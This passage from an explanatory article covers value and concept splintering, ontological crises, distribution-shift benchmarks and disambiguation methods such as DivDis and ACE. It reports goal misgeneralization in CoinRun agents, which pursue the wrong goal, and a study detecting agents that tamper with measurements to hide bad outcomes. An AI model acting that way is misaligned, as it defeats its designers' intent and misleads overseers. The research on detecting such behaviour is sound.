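When the splintered concept defines a goal or a reward, Franklin and colleagues speak of value splintering, and they call the remedy value extrapolation.

### Natural refactorings

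Armstrong starts by saying that a refinement splinters R whenever two refactorings disagree about something that can occur, but finds this definition far too strict, because every concept would splinter whenever anything new appeared. If a factory with a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs gets one more ordinary rube, "count the red objects" and "count the red objects except the new one" both match the old reward function but disagree about the new rube.

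The philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" raises the same problem for ordinary predictions. Roughly, an object is grue if it is green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far fits "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green".

Armstrong therefore considers only natural refactorings. R′ is a natural refactoring of R if

1. R′ ≈ R∘q on E′₀, so it roughly matches the old rewards wherever the old model applied,
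2. R′ has a simple definition in terms of F′ and R, and
3. the features in F′ are themselves simply defined.

The new model M′ splinters the reward function R if R has no natural refactoring on M′, or has several that differ by more than a small amount. A feature splinters if a reward for that feature would splinter, and a model splinters if at least one of its features does. For example, "total rest mass" splinters in the move from Newtonian mechanics to special relativity.

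In the factory, counting red objects and counting cubes are both simple, and they disagree about 50 objects, so "rube" has splintered.

The order of the steps also matters. Suppose engineers first extend a color-only model from the training objects to all 250 objects, then add shape to the model. Counting red objects extends naturally at each step. But someone who compares the final model with the training data will see that the original reward could equally have referred to cubes. The engineers chose color in the first step without noticing. Armstrong concludes that a system should always check for splintering against its model of the training data.

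### How vague is the definition?

Armstrong calls several terms in the definition "weaselly", including "simply" and the signs for approximate equality.

Approximate equality is probably the smaller problem. If one rube in a billion is furry, the counts of red and of smooth objects differ by one part in a billion. A factory that recovers metal can ignore that difference. If a single mistake could kill someone, the tolerance would have to be much stricter, and the formalism doesn't specify how strict.

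Armstrong prefers to measure degrees of splintering, and has suggested one measure that takes the consequences into account. Give each candidate reward function r the weight f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)), where d is its distance from R on the labeled data and c is its complexity. Let m(r) be the highest expected score on r that a system could achieve if it pursued only r. The amount of splintering is then

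Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r)

Suppose a robot can carry 20 objects, and "collect red objects" and "collect cubes" each have a weight of ½. If there are plenty of red cubes, the robot can take 20 of them and get a perfect score on both goals, so the measure is zero. If only red eggs and blue cubes are left, the robot could score 20 on either goal alone, but any load of 20 scores 10 on the mixture, so the measure is 20 − 10 = 10. This measure seems more useful than a count of ambiguous objects, because ambiguity does no harm if the robot can satisfy every interpretation at once.

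"Simply" is harder to define. Whether a definition is simple depends on which features we start from. If a language had "grue" as a basic word, "green" would need the complicated definition. Armstrong points out that a new model could record either the temperature itself or its distance from some standard value, and that this choice matters a great deal. The third condition is meant to exclude contrived features, but it requires its own standard of simplicity.

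In episode 18 of AXRP (2022), a podcast about risks from AI, Daniel Filan asked Armstrong whether splintering happens all the time. Filan gave the example of his preference for a high bank balance. He could extend it to wanting a high balance forever, or to wanting a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one after that. Because the blockchain keeps reaching new lengths, his preference would seem to splinter constantly.

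Armstrong agreed that it is, but replied that only a small family of extensions is worth considering. He excluded sudden reversals partly on grounds of complexity, but more because human values generally don't behave this way and people, if asked, would say they don't want theirs to. This is a sensible way to choose between extensions, but it makes the definition depend on knowledge of human values, so a machine without that knowledge couldn't use it to detect splintering.

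A natural extension can also be wrong. One reader of Armstrong's account imagined a factory manager who keeps a rube and a blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot that extends its task in the simplest way would put them in the bins with the others. To leave them alone, it would need an exception for two particular objects, the kind of rule that the simplicity condition excludes.

### Ontological crises

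The problem of carrying a goal into a new model is older than the term "splintering". *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is defined in terms of its ontology, or its picture of what exists. For example, the agent may have to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If it then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, it may face an ontological crisis, in which its goal is no longer well defined.

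De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new ontology O₁ into the old ontology O₀. If φ is the translation and U is the old utility function, the new utility function is U∘φ. This is much like Armstrong's R∘q, except that φ can map a new state to several old ones, with a probability for each. To find φ, de Blanc uses a program to search for translations in both directions that make each ontology's predictions match the other's as closely as possible.

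In the paper's test case, an agent models its world as a corridor with four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its model is then replaced with one that has five locations. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and divided the new middle location about evenly between the two old interior ones. The translated goal was still to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

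Other goals would have translated less clearly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second location from the left, the same translation would assign a utility of 1 to the new second location and about 0.5 to the middle one.

The method also hides ambiguity. "The right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same place in the old corridor, but they are different places in the new one. De Blanc mentions the second reading, which would put the agent one step short of the right end, but considers it a stretch. The program returned only one answer. By Armstrong's definition, an agent should at least notice that there are two readings, if both count as simple.

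### Splintering, covariate shift and concept drift

When red eggs arrive at the factory, P(X) changes while the rules for red cubes and blue eggs stay the same, as in covariate shift. But the training data contain no red eggs, so they don't determine P(Y | X) for a red egg. If the factory's owners always meant cubes, this is covariate shift with no overlap, which importance weighting can't correct. If the owners never thought about red eggs, there is no fact about whether P(Y | X) has changed.

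So the training data can leave a concept ambiguous even when the labeling rule stays the same. Concept drift would involve a change to that rule, such as a decision to put ordinary red cubes in the blegg bin.

How to describe the shift also depends on which features the model uses. If a model of death uses only the heartbeat, the same input, a stopped heart, now requires a different answer for the surgical patient, which is concept drift. If it also uses brain activity and whether the patient is on a heart-lung machine, the surgical patient is a new kind of input, and the correct answers for the old inputs haven't changed.

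Unlike pure concept drift, this kind of splintering can show up in unlabeled data. A classifier that sorts by color and one that sorts by shape agree on every object in training but disagree on 20% of objects after deployment. Measuring this disagreement doesn't require knowing what a rube is. The bound from Ben-David and colleagues uses the same quantity. If these two are the only classifiers under consideration, the divergence term is 20 percentage points. If "rube" means a cube, the other two terms are zero, so the bound on the color classifier's error is 20%, which equals its actual error.

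Armstrong reached a similar conclusion from work with simple images. In the AXRP interview, he describes training images that each show the same digit twice, one above the other, with the label "zero" or "one". People see the upper and lower digits as two features, but a classifier could rely on any curve in either digit, so there are hundreds of possible features. Unlabeled images of a zero above a one show that the two digits can differ, which makes them worth distinguishing as features.

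However, unlabeled data can't show which of the competing classifiers is right. Someone who knows the answer has to supply labels.

### Whether people know the answer

Developers often know which concept they want a model to learn. Franklin and colleagues mention a classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays but was detecting chest drains, which are used to treat them. Its developers plainly wanted the diagnosis. The label was ambiguous only because the images didn't separate the two, and X-rays of patients with untreated collapsed lungs would have removed the ambiguity.

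In other cases, the answer depends on why someone is asking. In *Disguised Queries*, bleggs usually contain vanadium and rubes contain palladium, but about 2% of ordinary-looking bleggs contain palladium instead. A worker who finds one of these should put it in the rube bin, since the point of sorting is to recover the metals. But a worker who wants to guess whether it glows in the dark should treat it as a blegg. A developer who asks people to label "bleggs" without telling them the purpose may get a mixture of answers to two questions.

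Cases are hard when people haven't settled what they want. Armstrong's example is human rights, which were fairly easy to extend because the boundary between humans and other animals is clear. Where the boundary is less clear, as with embryos, people disagree bitterly, and the concept of human rights would be much harder to apply if large numbers of Neanderthals had survived. Sometimes a concept can have two good successors, and people don't have to choose between them. For example, "temperature" now refers both to a quantity in physics and to a sensation.

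More labels don't necessarily help in such cases. Suppose the factory asks workers to label the 50 mixed objects, and each worker is equally likely to say "rube" or "blegg" for any of them. On average, no classifier can match more than half of those labels, so the best expected accuracy on all 250 objects is 90%. A classifier that scored 100% in training would appear to have deteriorated by 10 points, and a newly trained one would do no better. Checking how often the labelers agree with each other would be worthwhile before treating such a drop as a fault in the model.

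### Does splintering happen to a model, or does the model do it?

One commenter on Armstrong's proposal objected that splintering is only weakly related to out-of-distribution data. Suppose a classifier trained on black cats and white dogs learns to go by color, and we then show it white cats and black dogs. It will make mistakes on this out-of-distribution data, but it hasn't refined anything, since its features and probabilities are the same as before. The commenter concluded that a learning system causes its own splintering, whereas going out-of-distribution happens to a classifier. We could instead say that splintering can come from a change in the data or in the system's own features.

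Armstrong asked why the difference mattered, since methods for dealing with one situation may also work for the other. The commenter replied that it matters for prevention. To guard against a change in the data, engineers can improve the system's surroundings or have it detect unfamiliar inputs. To guard against a change in the features, they have to design the learning process differently. Armstrong was more interested in what a system can do on its own once it detects signs that it is out of distribution.

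In the cat and dog example, the commenter is right that the classifier itself hasn't changed.

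## Experiments on extending an ambiguous concept

Researchers have recreated the problem of the bleggs and rubes with photographs. In the Waterbirds-CC dataset, every labeled picture shows either a waterbird in front of water or a landbird in front of land. The labels refer to the birds, but a classifier can get all of them right using only the background. The pictures it classifies later also include waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

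Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trained an ordinary classifier on this collection. It was right only 7% of the time on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, so it had evidently learned mostly about backgrounds. More labeled pictures of the same kind would not have helped, because they would fit both readings equally well.

### DivDis

Their own method, DivDis, trains several classifiers that fit the labels in different ways and then uses a few additional labels to choose one. This is a simple form of what Franklin and colleagues call concept extrapolation. The steps are:

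1. Developers collect labeled data from the training setting and unlabeled data from the new one.
2. They train a neural network with two or more "heads", which are output layers that each give their own answer. Every head has to match the labels.
3. During the same training, they penalize the heads if one head's answers on the unlabeled data help to predict another's.
4. They find the unlabeled examples on which the heads disagree most, ask a person to label a few of them (usually 16), and keep the head that gets the most right.

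For heads f₁ to f_N, training minimizes

Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

L_xent is the cross-entropy on the labeled data, the standard penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The other two terms use the heads' answers ŷ on the unlabeled data:

L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = D_KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ) )

L_reg(fᵢ) = D_KL( p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero if they are the same. L_MI is therefore the mutual information between two heads, which is zero when their answers are statistically independent. The optional term L_reg keeps each head's overall proportion of answers close to an expected proportion p(y), so that a head can't label every new picture a waterbird. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two terms count.

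Lee and colleagues penalize dependence between heads rather than agreement, because a head that always predicts the opposite of another head relies on the same features. Suppose two heads each classify half of the new pictures as waterbirds. Their mutual information is 1 bit whether they always agree or always disagree. It is zero if they agree on exactly half of the pictures, as they would if one classified by bird, the other by background, and all four combinations of bird and background were equally common.

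The table gives the accuracy for the worst-performing combination of the two features. The CelebA tasks use portraits of celebrities. In MultiNLI-CC, the classifier judges how two sentences are related, and every contradiction in the labeled data includes negation words.

| Task | Feature the labels refer to | Competing feature | Ordinary training | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | Bird | Background | 7.0% | 82.4% |
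| CelebA-CC-1 | Open mouth | Lipstick | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| CelebA-CC-2 | "Attractive" | Smile | 41.1% | 68.5% |
| CelebA-CC-3 | Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 67.1% |
| CelebA-CC-4 | Heavy makeup | Big lips | 23.0% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI-CC | Contradiction | Negation words | 22.8% | 71.5% |

This comparison favors DivDis, since the ordinary classifiers had neither the unlabeled data nor the additional labels. Two other tests are fairer. DivDis with four labels from the new setting did better than two methods that trained on 128 such labels. And when Lee and colleagues trained two networks independently and used labels to pick the better one, that network reached only 36% on Waterbirds-CC, so the disagreement penalty matters. But on the wavy hair task, DivDis did worse than ordinary training.

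The gain was also much smaller on a naturally occurring correlation. In the chest X-rays mentioned earlier, where drains often accompany a collapsed lung, DivDis raised the AUROC for patients without drains from 0.717 to 0.737. The researchers had selected the unlabeled X-rays so that half showed drains. A hospital could do this only if someone had already noticed the drains and marked which X-rays showed them.

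### HappyFaces and the mix rate

In 2022 Aligned AI, the Oxford company where Armstrong works, released a benchmark called HappyFaces. Each image is a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labeled images, smiling faces always have "HAPPY" and the others always have "SAD". The unlabeled images contain all four combinations of expression and word. The task is to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word.

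The benchmark varies the mix rate, the share of unlabeled images in which the face and the word conflict. It has two scores: the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers exceed 90% accuracy, and the average performance at mix rates from 0 to 30%. The baseline accuracy is 75%, the average for two classifiers that both read the word and so score 100% on words and 50% on expressions.

Aligned AI reported 92.5% performance at a mix rate of 10% and a normalized average of 0.903 over the whole range. It had not published its method, and the figures are still the company's own claims. One reader objected that the task looked more like clustering than coping with a new setting, since an algorithm could sort the unlabeled images into four groups, find the two that match the labeled data, and combine the groups into two classifiers. That seems a fair description of this benchmark, which guarantees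 that the mixed images form two distinct groups.

Low mix rates are hard for DivDis. In the factory example, 50 of the 250 objects after deployment were red eggs or blue cubes, a mix rate of 20%. The two classifiers we want, one for color and one for shape, have a mutual information of about 0.28 bits on all 250 objects. To bring this to zero with the same overall proportions of answers, the heads would have to disagree on about 125 objects, including at least 75 ordinary red cubes and blue eggs. The penalty therefore pushes the heads away from the correct pair, while the labeled data pull them back.

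D-BAT, a related method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), has the opposite problem. It trains models one after another and rewards each for disagreeing with the earlier ones on every unlabeled example, which is appropriate only when the mix rate is 100%.

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested both methods on pictures that join a handwritten digit to a car or a truck. Each method did best at the mix rate its penalty assumes, and its accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other rates. Changing the weight of the penalty or adding more heads did not restore the lost accuracy.

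Aligned AI's method is the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, or ACE. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) gave the first full description of it. The developer first chooses a minimum mix rate, say 10%. In each round, training finds the 10% of unlabeled examples on which the heads disagree most and makes the heads disagree more confidently on those examples. It leaves the other examples alone, so the heads can still agree about ordinary red cubes.

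For two heads, Daniels and colleagues prove when the correct pair of classifiers gets the lowest possible penalty:

| Method | What training rewards on unlabeled data | Mix rate at which the correct pair scores best |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Independent answers | 50%, if both classes are equally common |
| D-BAT | Opposite answers on every example | 100% |
| ACE | Opposite answers on a chosen share of examples | That share or higher |

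Their experiments mostly support this. Averaged over six collections of images and text, ACE with a minimum of 10% did best when the true mix rate was 10%. With a minimum of 50%, it did best at true rates of 50% and above, but poorly below that. So the developer has to guess the mix rate, and ACE performs poorly if the guess is too high. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several values and taking the highest one that doesn't sharply increase the loss on held-out data. This worked reasonably well, but they set the cutoff for a sharp increase using the true mix rates and test results, which a developer wouldn't have.

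The penalties may also need improvement. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that several common losses for training models to disagree are inconsistent, meaning a model can minimize the loss without disagreeing as much as possible. It proposes a replacement loss that methods like D-BAT could also use.

### An agent trained to reach a coin

The same ambiguity can affect agents trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behavior to earn more reward. CoinRun, from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to collect a coin at the far right, its only source of reward. Since the coin is always at the end of the level, "get the coin" and "go to the end" earn the same reward.

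In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The paper calls it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

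An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes touch it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by making the coin invisible. The trained agents missed the coin somewhat less often than expected from this estimate, so they may not have ignored it entirely.

"Go to the end" was ambiguous too. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent kept moving right and passed through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. The agent's behavior fits the goal "move right", its reward estimates fit "reach the wall", and neither fits "get the coin".

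*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and again found that the agent typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) includes a related game in which agents collect keys to open chests but earn rewards only for the chests. The low-scoring agents were still good at collecting keys, so they had not simply lost their skills.

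Making training slightly more varied can remedy the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In the 2022 replication, spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough. However, developers have to anticipate the ambiguity. DeepMind (2022) describes a case its researchers had not designed, in which an agent had to visit colored spheres in the right order. It learned to follow an "expert" agent, a strategy that works only as long as the expert gets the order right.

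Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried in *CoinRun* to correct the agent without giving it any rewards in the new levels. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. The ACE agent then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. From these images and the original rewards, ACE produced two candidate reward functions, roughly "reach the right end" and "get the coin". A person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each function and chose the coin function. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps, using ACE's estimate of that reward. A "prudent" version had no human help and pursued the average of the two rewards.

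| Agent | New levels in which it got the coin (of 50,000) |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| "Prudent" ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent with one human choice | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues call this a more than fourfold improvement over the standard agent. They are comparing the two agents' gains over random rightward movement, which were 16.2 and 3.6 percentage points. The ACE agent got the coin in about 21% more levels than the standard agent, but still missed it in 28% of levels. The paper gives no figure for an agent trained with real rewards on randomly placed coins, so it's hard to know how many of these misses are due to the wrong goal and how many to the difficulty of the levels.

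Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent also had some practice in the new levels, although its 100,000 steps there were few compared with the 200 million of the original training. In one level, the ACE agent went back for a coin while the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall, which is better evidence that the ACE agent's goal had changed.

I think the paper's claim to have solved the CoinRun challenge is too strong.

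The paper also describes ACE as proprietary and doesn't give the algorithm, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment from it. Daniels and colleagues later published a version for classifiers but did not revisit CoinRun, so these figures still come only from the company.

### Conditions for success

All these methods need unlabeled data from the new setting. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues criticize the existing approach for depending on such samples and for the amount of computation it requires (*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, 2024). A spam filter's developer has no examples of next year's sales pitches at launch. The filter could collect them once they arrive, but it would make mistakes in the meantime.

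The network also has to be able to learn the feature that people want. Lee and colleagues tested this with collages of four small images: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a photograph of an object. In the labeled data, all four images matched the label. With four heads, the best head for each feature scored 99.4% on digits, 75.1% on house numbers, 66.1% on clothing and 53.4% on photographs. Guessing would score 50%. If people had wanted the network to classify the photographs, no choice of head would have helped much.

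Accuracy depends heavily on the starting network. Benoit and colleagues compared networks with different designs and prior training, and found that the second-best network was 10 to 20 points less accurate than the best. No network was best on both of their datasets, and adding more heads did not close the gap.

They also prove that disagreement alone doesn't guarantee that any classifier is right more than half of the time. Suppose two new objects are both rubes. One classifier calls neither a rube, another only the first, and a third only the second. Any two of them disagree on at least one object, yet none is right about both. Benoit and colleagues show that such sets of classifiers exist for any number of new examples, even with almost twice as many classifiers as examples. In practice, success depends on the network's tendency to learn features that people find meaningful. Daniels and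 colleagues acknowledge that heads can instead learn to disagree over something irrelevant.

If the heads do learn the right features, choosing between them takes little work. In the factory, one label for a red egg would be enough to choose between color and shape. With randomly chosen objects, it would take 14 labels to have a 95% chance of including a mixed one. Lee and colleagues found a similar difference on the digit-and-vehicle pictures, where one well-chosen label was enough and 32 randomly chosen ones also worked. A person can sometimes choose without new labels by looking at heat maps that show which part of a picture each head relies on.

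Occasionally the structure of the problem determines the choice in advance. Daniels and colleagues applied ACE to cases where an agent may tamper with measurements to hide a bad outcome. Tampering can only make a bad outcome look good, so when the two heads disagree, the right answer is "bad". ACE came within one point of the best method's AUROC on one of two datasets and beat the simple baselines on the other.

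All of this assumes that someone knows what the label was supposed to mean. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. They count this as goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines. Designers who had never considered the difference would now have to decide whether they meant lines or yellow objects.

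## Benchmarks that vary one kind of shift at a time

In Waterbirds-CC, no labeled picture showed a waterbird on land. Most real training sets contain at least a few examples that break the misleading correlation, and many shifts involve no such correlation. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) built tests that let a researcher choose both the kind and the size of the shift.

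### Data as combinations of attributes

Wiles and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, describe each image by a list of attributes, y¹ to yᴷ. For a picture of a colored shape, these might be the shape, the color and the size. One of the attributes is the label that the model has to predict. The probability of an image x together with its attributes is

p(x, y¹, …, yᴷ) = p(y¹, …, yᴷ) p(x | y¹, …, yᴷ)

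The first factor on the right is how common each combination of attributes is, and the second is what images with that combination look like. By assumption, a shift changes only the first factor. For example, blue hearts may become more common, but they still look the same. As long as the shape is visible, the correct answer for each image also stays the same, so these tests involve covariate shift and no concept drift.

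The running example is dSprites, a collection of simple drawings of ellipses, hearts and squares, which the researchers colored red, green or blue. The model has to name the shape. In the test data, all nine combinations of shape and color are equally common. How common each combination is in the training data depends on the shift, as the tables below illustrate with invented counts for 900 training images.

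A spurious correlation links color to shape in training but not in the test:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | 298 | 1 | 1 |
| Heart | 1 | 298 | 1 |
| Square | 1 | 1 | 298 |

A classifier that uses only color gets 894 of these 900 images right (99.3%), but only a third of the test images.

In low-data drift, some values of an attribute are rare in training:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
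|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | 149 | 149 | 2 |
| Heart | 149 | 149 | 2 |
| Square | 149 | 149 | 2 |

In an unseen data shift, those values are missing from training altogether:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Heart | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Square | 150 | 150 | 0 |

When blue is rare or missing in training, color doesn't help predict shape, so the classifier can't learn it as a shortcut. But it may misclassify blue shapes. If it classifies every red and green shape correctly and guesses on the blue ones, it scores 78% on the test.

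Two rules keep the tasks solvable. The training data always include at least two values of the attribute, so a model can learn that color can vary without changing the shape. They also include at least one image that breaks any spurious correlation, because otherwise the label would be ambiguous, as it is in Waterbirds-CC.

Ordinary training in these experiments already draws rare combinations more often, which is a form of importance weighting. This helps less than one might expect, because with the spurious correlation above, each of the six exceptions would get a weight of 100 and the effective sample size would be about 13 images out of 900.

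### Nineteen methods on six datasets

Wiles and colleagues created these shifts in six image datasets. Four of them show simple objects, such as toys or shapes on a robot arm. The other two, Camelyon17 and iWildCam, are closer to practical use. In Camelyon17, the model has to detect tumors in microscope images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals. In iWildCam, it has to name the animal in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. To create a spurious correlation in Camelyon17, the researchers took tumor images from some hospitals and tumor-free images from the others, with a few exceptions. In iWildCam, they matched each camera location with a single species.

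They then compared 19 methods:

| Approach | Number of methods | Idea |
|---|---|---|
| Network design | 5 | Use a different type or size of network |
| Standard augmentation | 4 | Train on altered copies of the images, for example cropped or recolored |
| Learned augmentation | 1 | Train a second network (CycleGAN) to change one attribute, such as turning a red heart blue |
| Domain generalization | 5 | Push the network toward features that work in the same way in every training domain |
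| Adaptive methods | 2 | Give more weight to difficult examples, or adjust the network to each domain |
| Representation learning | 2 | Learn general features first, for example by pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs |

A "domain" here is a source of data, such as one hospital. The study included more than 85,000 trained models, with different settings, random seeds and amounts of rare data.

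Pretraining and augmentation helped in many cases, but no method was best in every case. CycleGAN was consistently the best under spurious correlation, which makes sense because it can produce the missing combinations. Pretraining was consistently the best under low-data drift. Under unseen data shift, pretraining and the standard ImageNet augmentation (random crops and color changes) ranked highest overall. But on Camelyon17 the best choices were augmentation or DANN, a domain generalization method that penalizes features from which a second network can identify the hospital. On iWildCam the best were the largest and the smallest of the five network designs, with about 86 million and 3 million parameters, so size alone evidently doesn't explain their performance.

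Augmentation worked when the alterations resembled how the attribute would change. Random color changes were essential on two of the datasets of simple objects, but they lowered accuracy on Camelyon17. Inverting the colors helped on two datasets and hurt on three. With a smaller training set, the standard augmentation methods did poorly, while pretraining and CycleGAN still helped.

The choice of label also mattered a great deal. When Wiles and colleagues reversed the dSprites task, so that models had to name the color of shapes they had never seen, every method was almost perfect, even though the images and the kind of shift were the same as before. The drop in accuracy under "unseen data shift" therefore depends on how the missing attribute interacts with the task, so a typical figure would be misleading.

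### Does anything beat ordinary training?

A year earlier, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had reached a more discouraging conclusion. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with eight specialized algorithms on seven image datasets. In each test, they trained on several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and tested on a held-out domain, such as sketches. They repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks.

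They also varied how they chose each algorithm's settings, such as its learning rate. This choice is difficult because a developer normally has no labeled data from the new domain to compare settings on. The table shows average accuracy in the held-out domains.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | Best of the eight algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% |
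| Each training domain in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% |

No algorithm beat ordinary training by as much as one point on average. Wiles and colleagues reported improvements over ordinary training and said this disagreed with the earlier study.

The two studies disagree mostly because they define "ordinary training" differently. On the five datasets of realistic images, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and used random crops, flips and color changes. Wiles and colleagues started from a plain network and counted pretraining and augmentation among the 19 methods. So the largest gains in the later study come mainly from techniques already in the earlier study's baseline. The two studies largely agree about the specialized algorithms. Wiles and colleagues found that domain generalization algorithms gave limited improvements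 and were rarely much better than standard augmentation.

The average also obscures one large gain, on Colored MNIST, a set of colored handwritten digits in which the link between color and label varies between domains. An algorithm called IRM scored 70.2%, against 58.5% for ordinary training, but only when the researchers chose its settings using the test domain. With settings chosen using the training domains, both scored about 52%. IRM could apparently exploit the differences between domains, but the researchers could not tell from the training data which settings would make it do so.

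Choosing settings is still a problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that validation scores greatly overestimated test performance when only a few validation images broke the correlation. If there are two such images, a long enough search over settings will find a model that gets both right by luck.

Newer methods seem to do slightly better. On PACS, which contains photographs, cartoons, paintings and sketches, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists 83.8% for ordinary training and 87.3% for the best method. IRM and CORAL, two of the eight older algorithms, are still slightly below ordinary training. The best method routes images through different parts of a network, so some of its advantage may come from the network design rather than better handling of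 the shift.

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, extended the approach of Wiles and colleagues to combinations of shifts, such as both a spurious correlation with background color and object colors absent from the training data. They tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets and trained over 100,000 models. Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, but their effects didn't simply add up. When one shift was much harder than the others, it accounted for most of the difficulty.

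They also found that a method that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others, even if it was designed for only one. Standard augmentation did best overall. These findings are more encouraging than those from 2021, although the best method could still differ from one dataset to another.

### WILDS, BREEDS and ImageNet-C

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets in which the shift comes from how people collected the data. In iWildCam, the test pictures come from cameras not used for the training set, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds. In Camelyon17, the training data come from three hospitals, and the validation and test data come from two others, with different staining and imaging. FMoW, a set of satellite images labeled by land use, has training images from 2002 to 2013 and test images from 2016 to 2018. Its main score is accuracy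 in the region of the world where the model does worst.

These shifts are realistic, but they combine more than one kind of change. In iWildCam, for example, the backgrounds are new and the animals also appear in different proportions, so we can't tell how much each change contributes to a fall in accuracy.

Accuracy can fall substantially when a model is tested on images from new hospitals. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a network trained from scratch on Camelyon17 was 96.6% accurate on new images from the three training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% accurate on images from the two held-out hospitals.

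Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, tested whether models recognize a familiar category when its members are of an unfamiliar type. A model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognize Dalmatians. To build such tests, the researchers:

1. grouped ImageNet's categories into broader classes, using a hierarchy of word meanings that they had edited so that members of a class look alike,
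2. chose a level of the hierarchy, which sets how broad the classes are, and
3. split the types within each class at random, with half for training and half for testing.

"Fine-grained" has two meanings here. Wiles and colleagues use it for an analysis that separates kinds and amounts of shift, while in BREEDS it describes a task with narrow classes. Narrow classes can be harder to tell apart, but they make the shift smaller, since two kinds of bear have more in common than two kinds of mammal.

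The models' accuracy was more than 30% lower on the unfamiliar types in most cases. Santurkar and colleagues also tested people, showing annotators training images from two unnamed classes and asking them to assign test images to one or the other. The annotators' accuracy fell only slightly on the unfamiliar types. The concepts had therefore not splintered for people, who could extend them from the same kind of examples without knowing the classes' names.

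Because the types were split at random, neither half should be harder than the other on average, so training on the test types should be able to remove most of the fall in accuracy. Networks trained directly on those types did perform much better. Retraining only the last layer of the old network recovered part of the lost accuracy, so the old network had already learned many useful features. With methods designed to protect networks against noise and other image distortions, models kept at most a few percentage points more of their accuracy.

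ImageNet-C is the simplest of these benchmarks to construct. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applies four groups of distortions to ImageNet test photographs: noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital artifacts. Each distortion has five levels of intensity, and the labels stay the same. Because every distorted image has an undistorted original, a fall in accuracy must be due to the distortion. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) notes that the benchmark leaves out rotated, displaced and partly hidden objects.

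### Accuracy before and after a shift

If a developer has several models and no labeled data from the new setting, picking the one that is most accurate on the old data often works in practice. The theoretical bound from Ben-David and colleagues gives little support for this method, because it allows a wide range of outcomes for each model.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, ran experiments with more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbor classifiers to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on data from its training distribution and on shifted data. For many shifts, the results lay close to a line:

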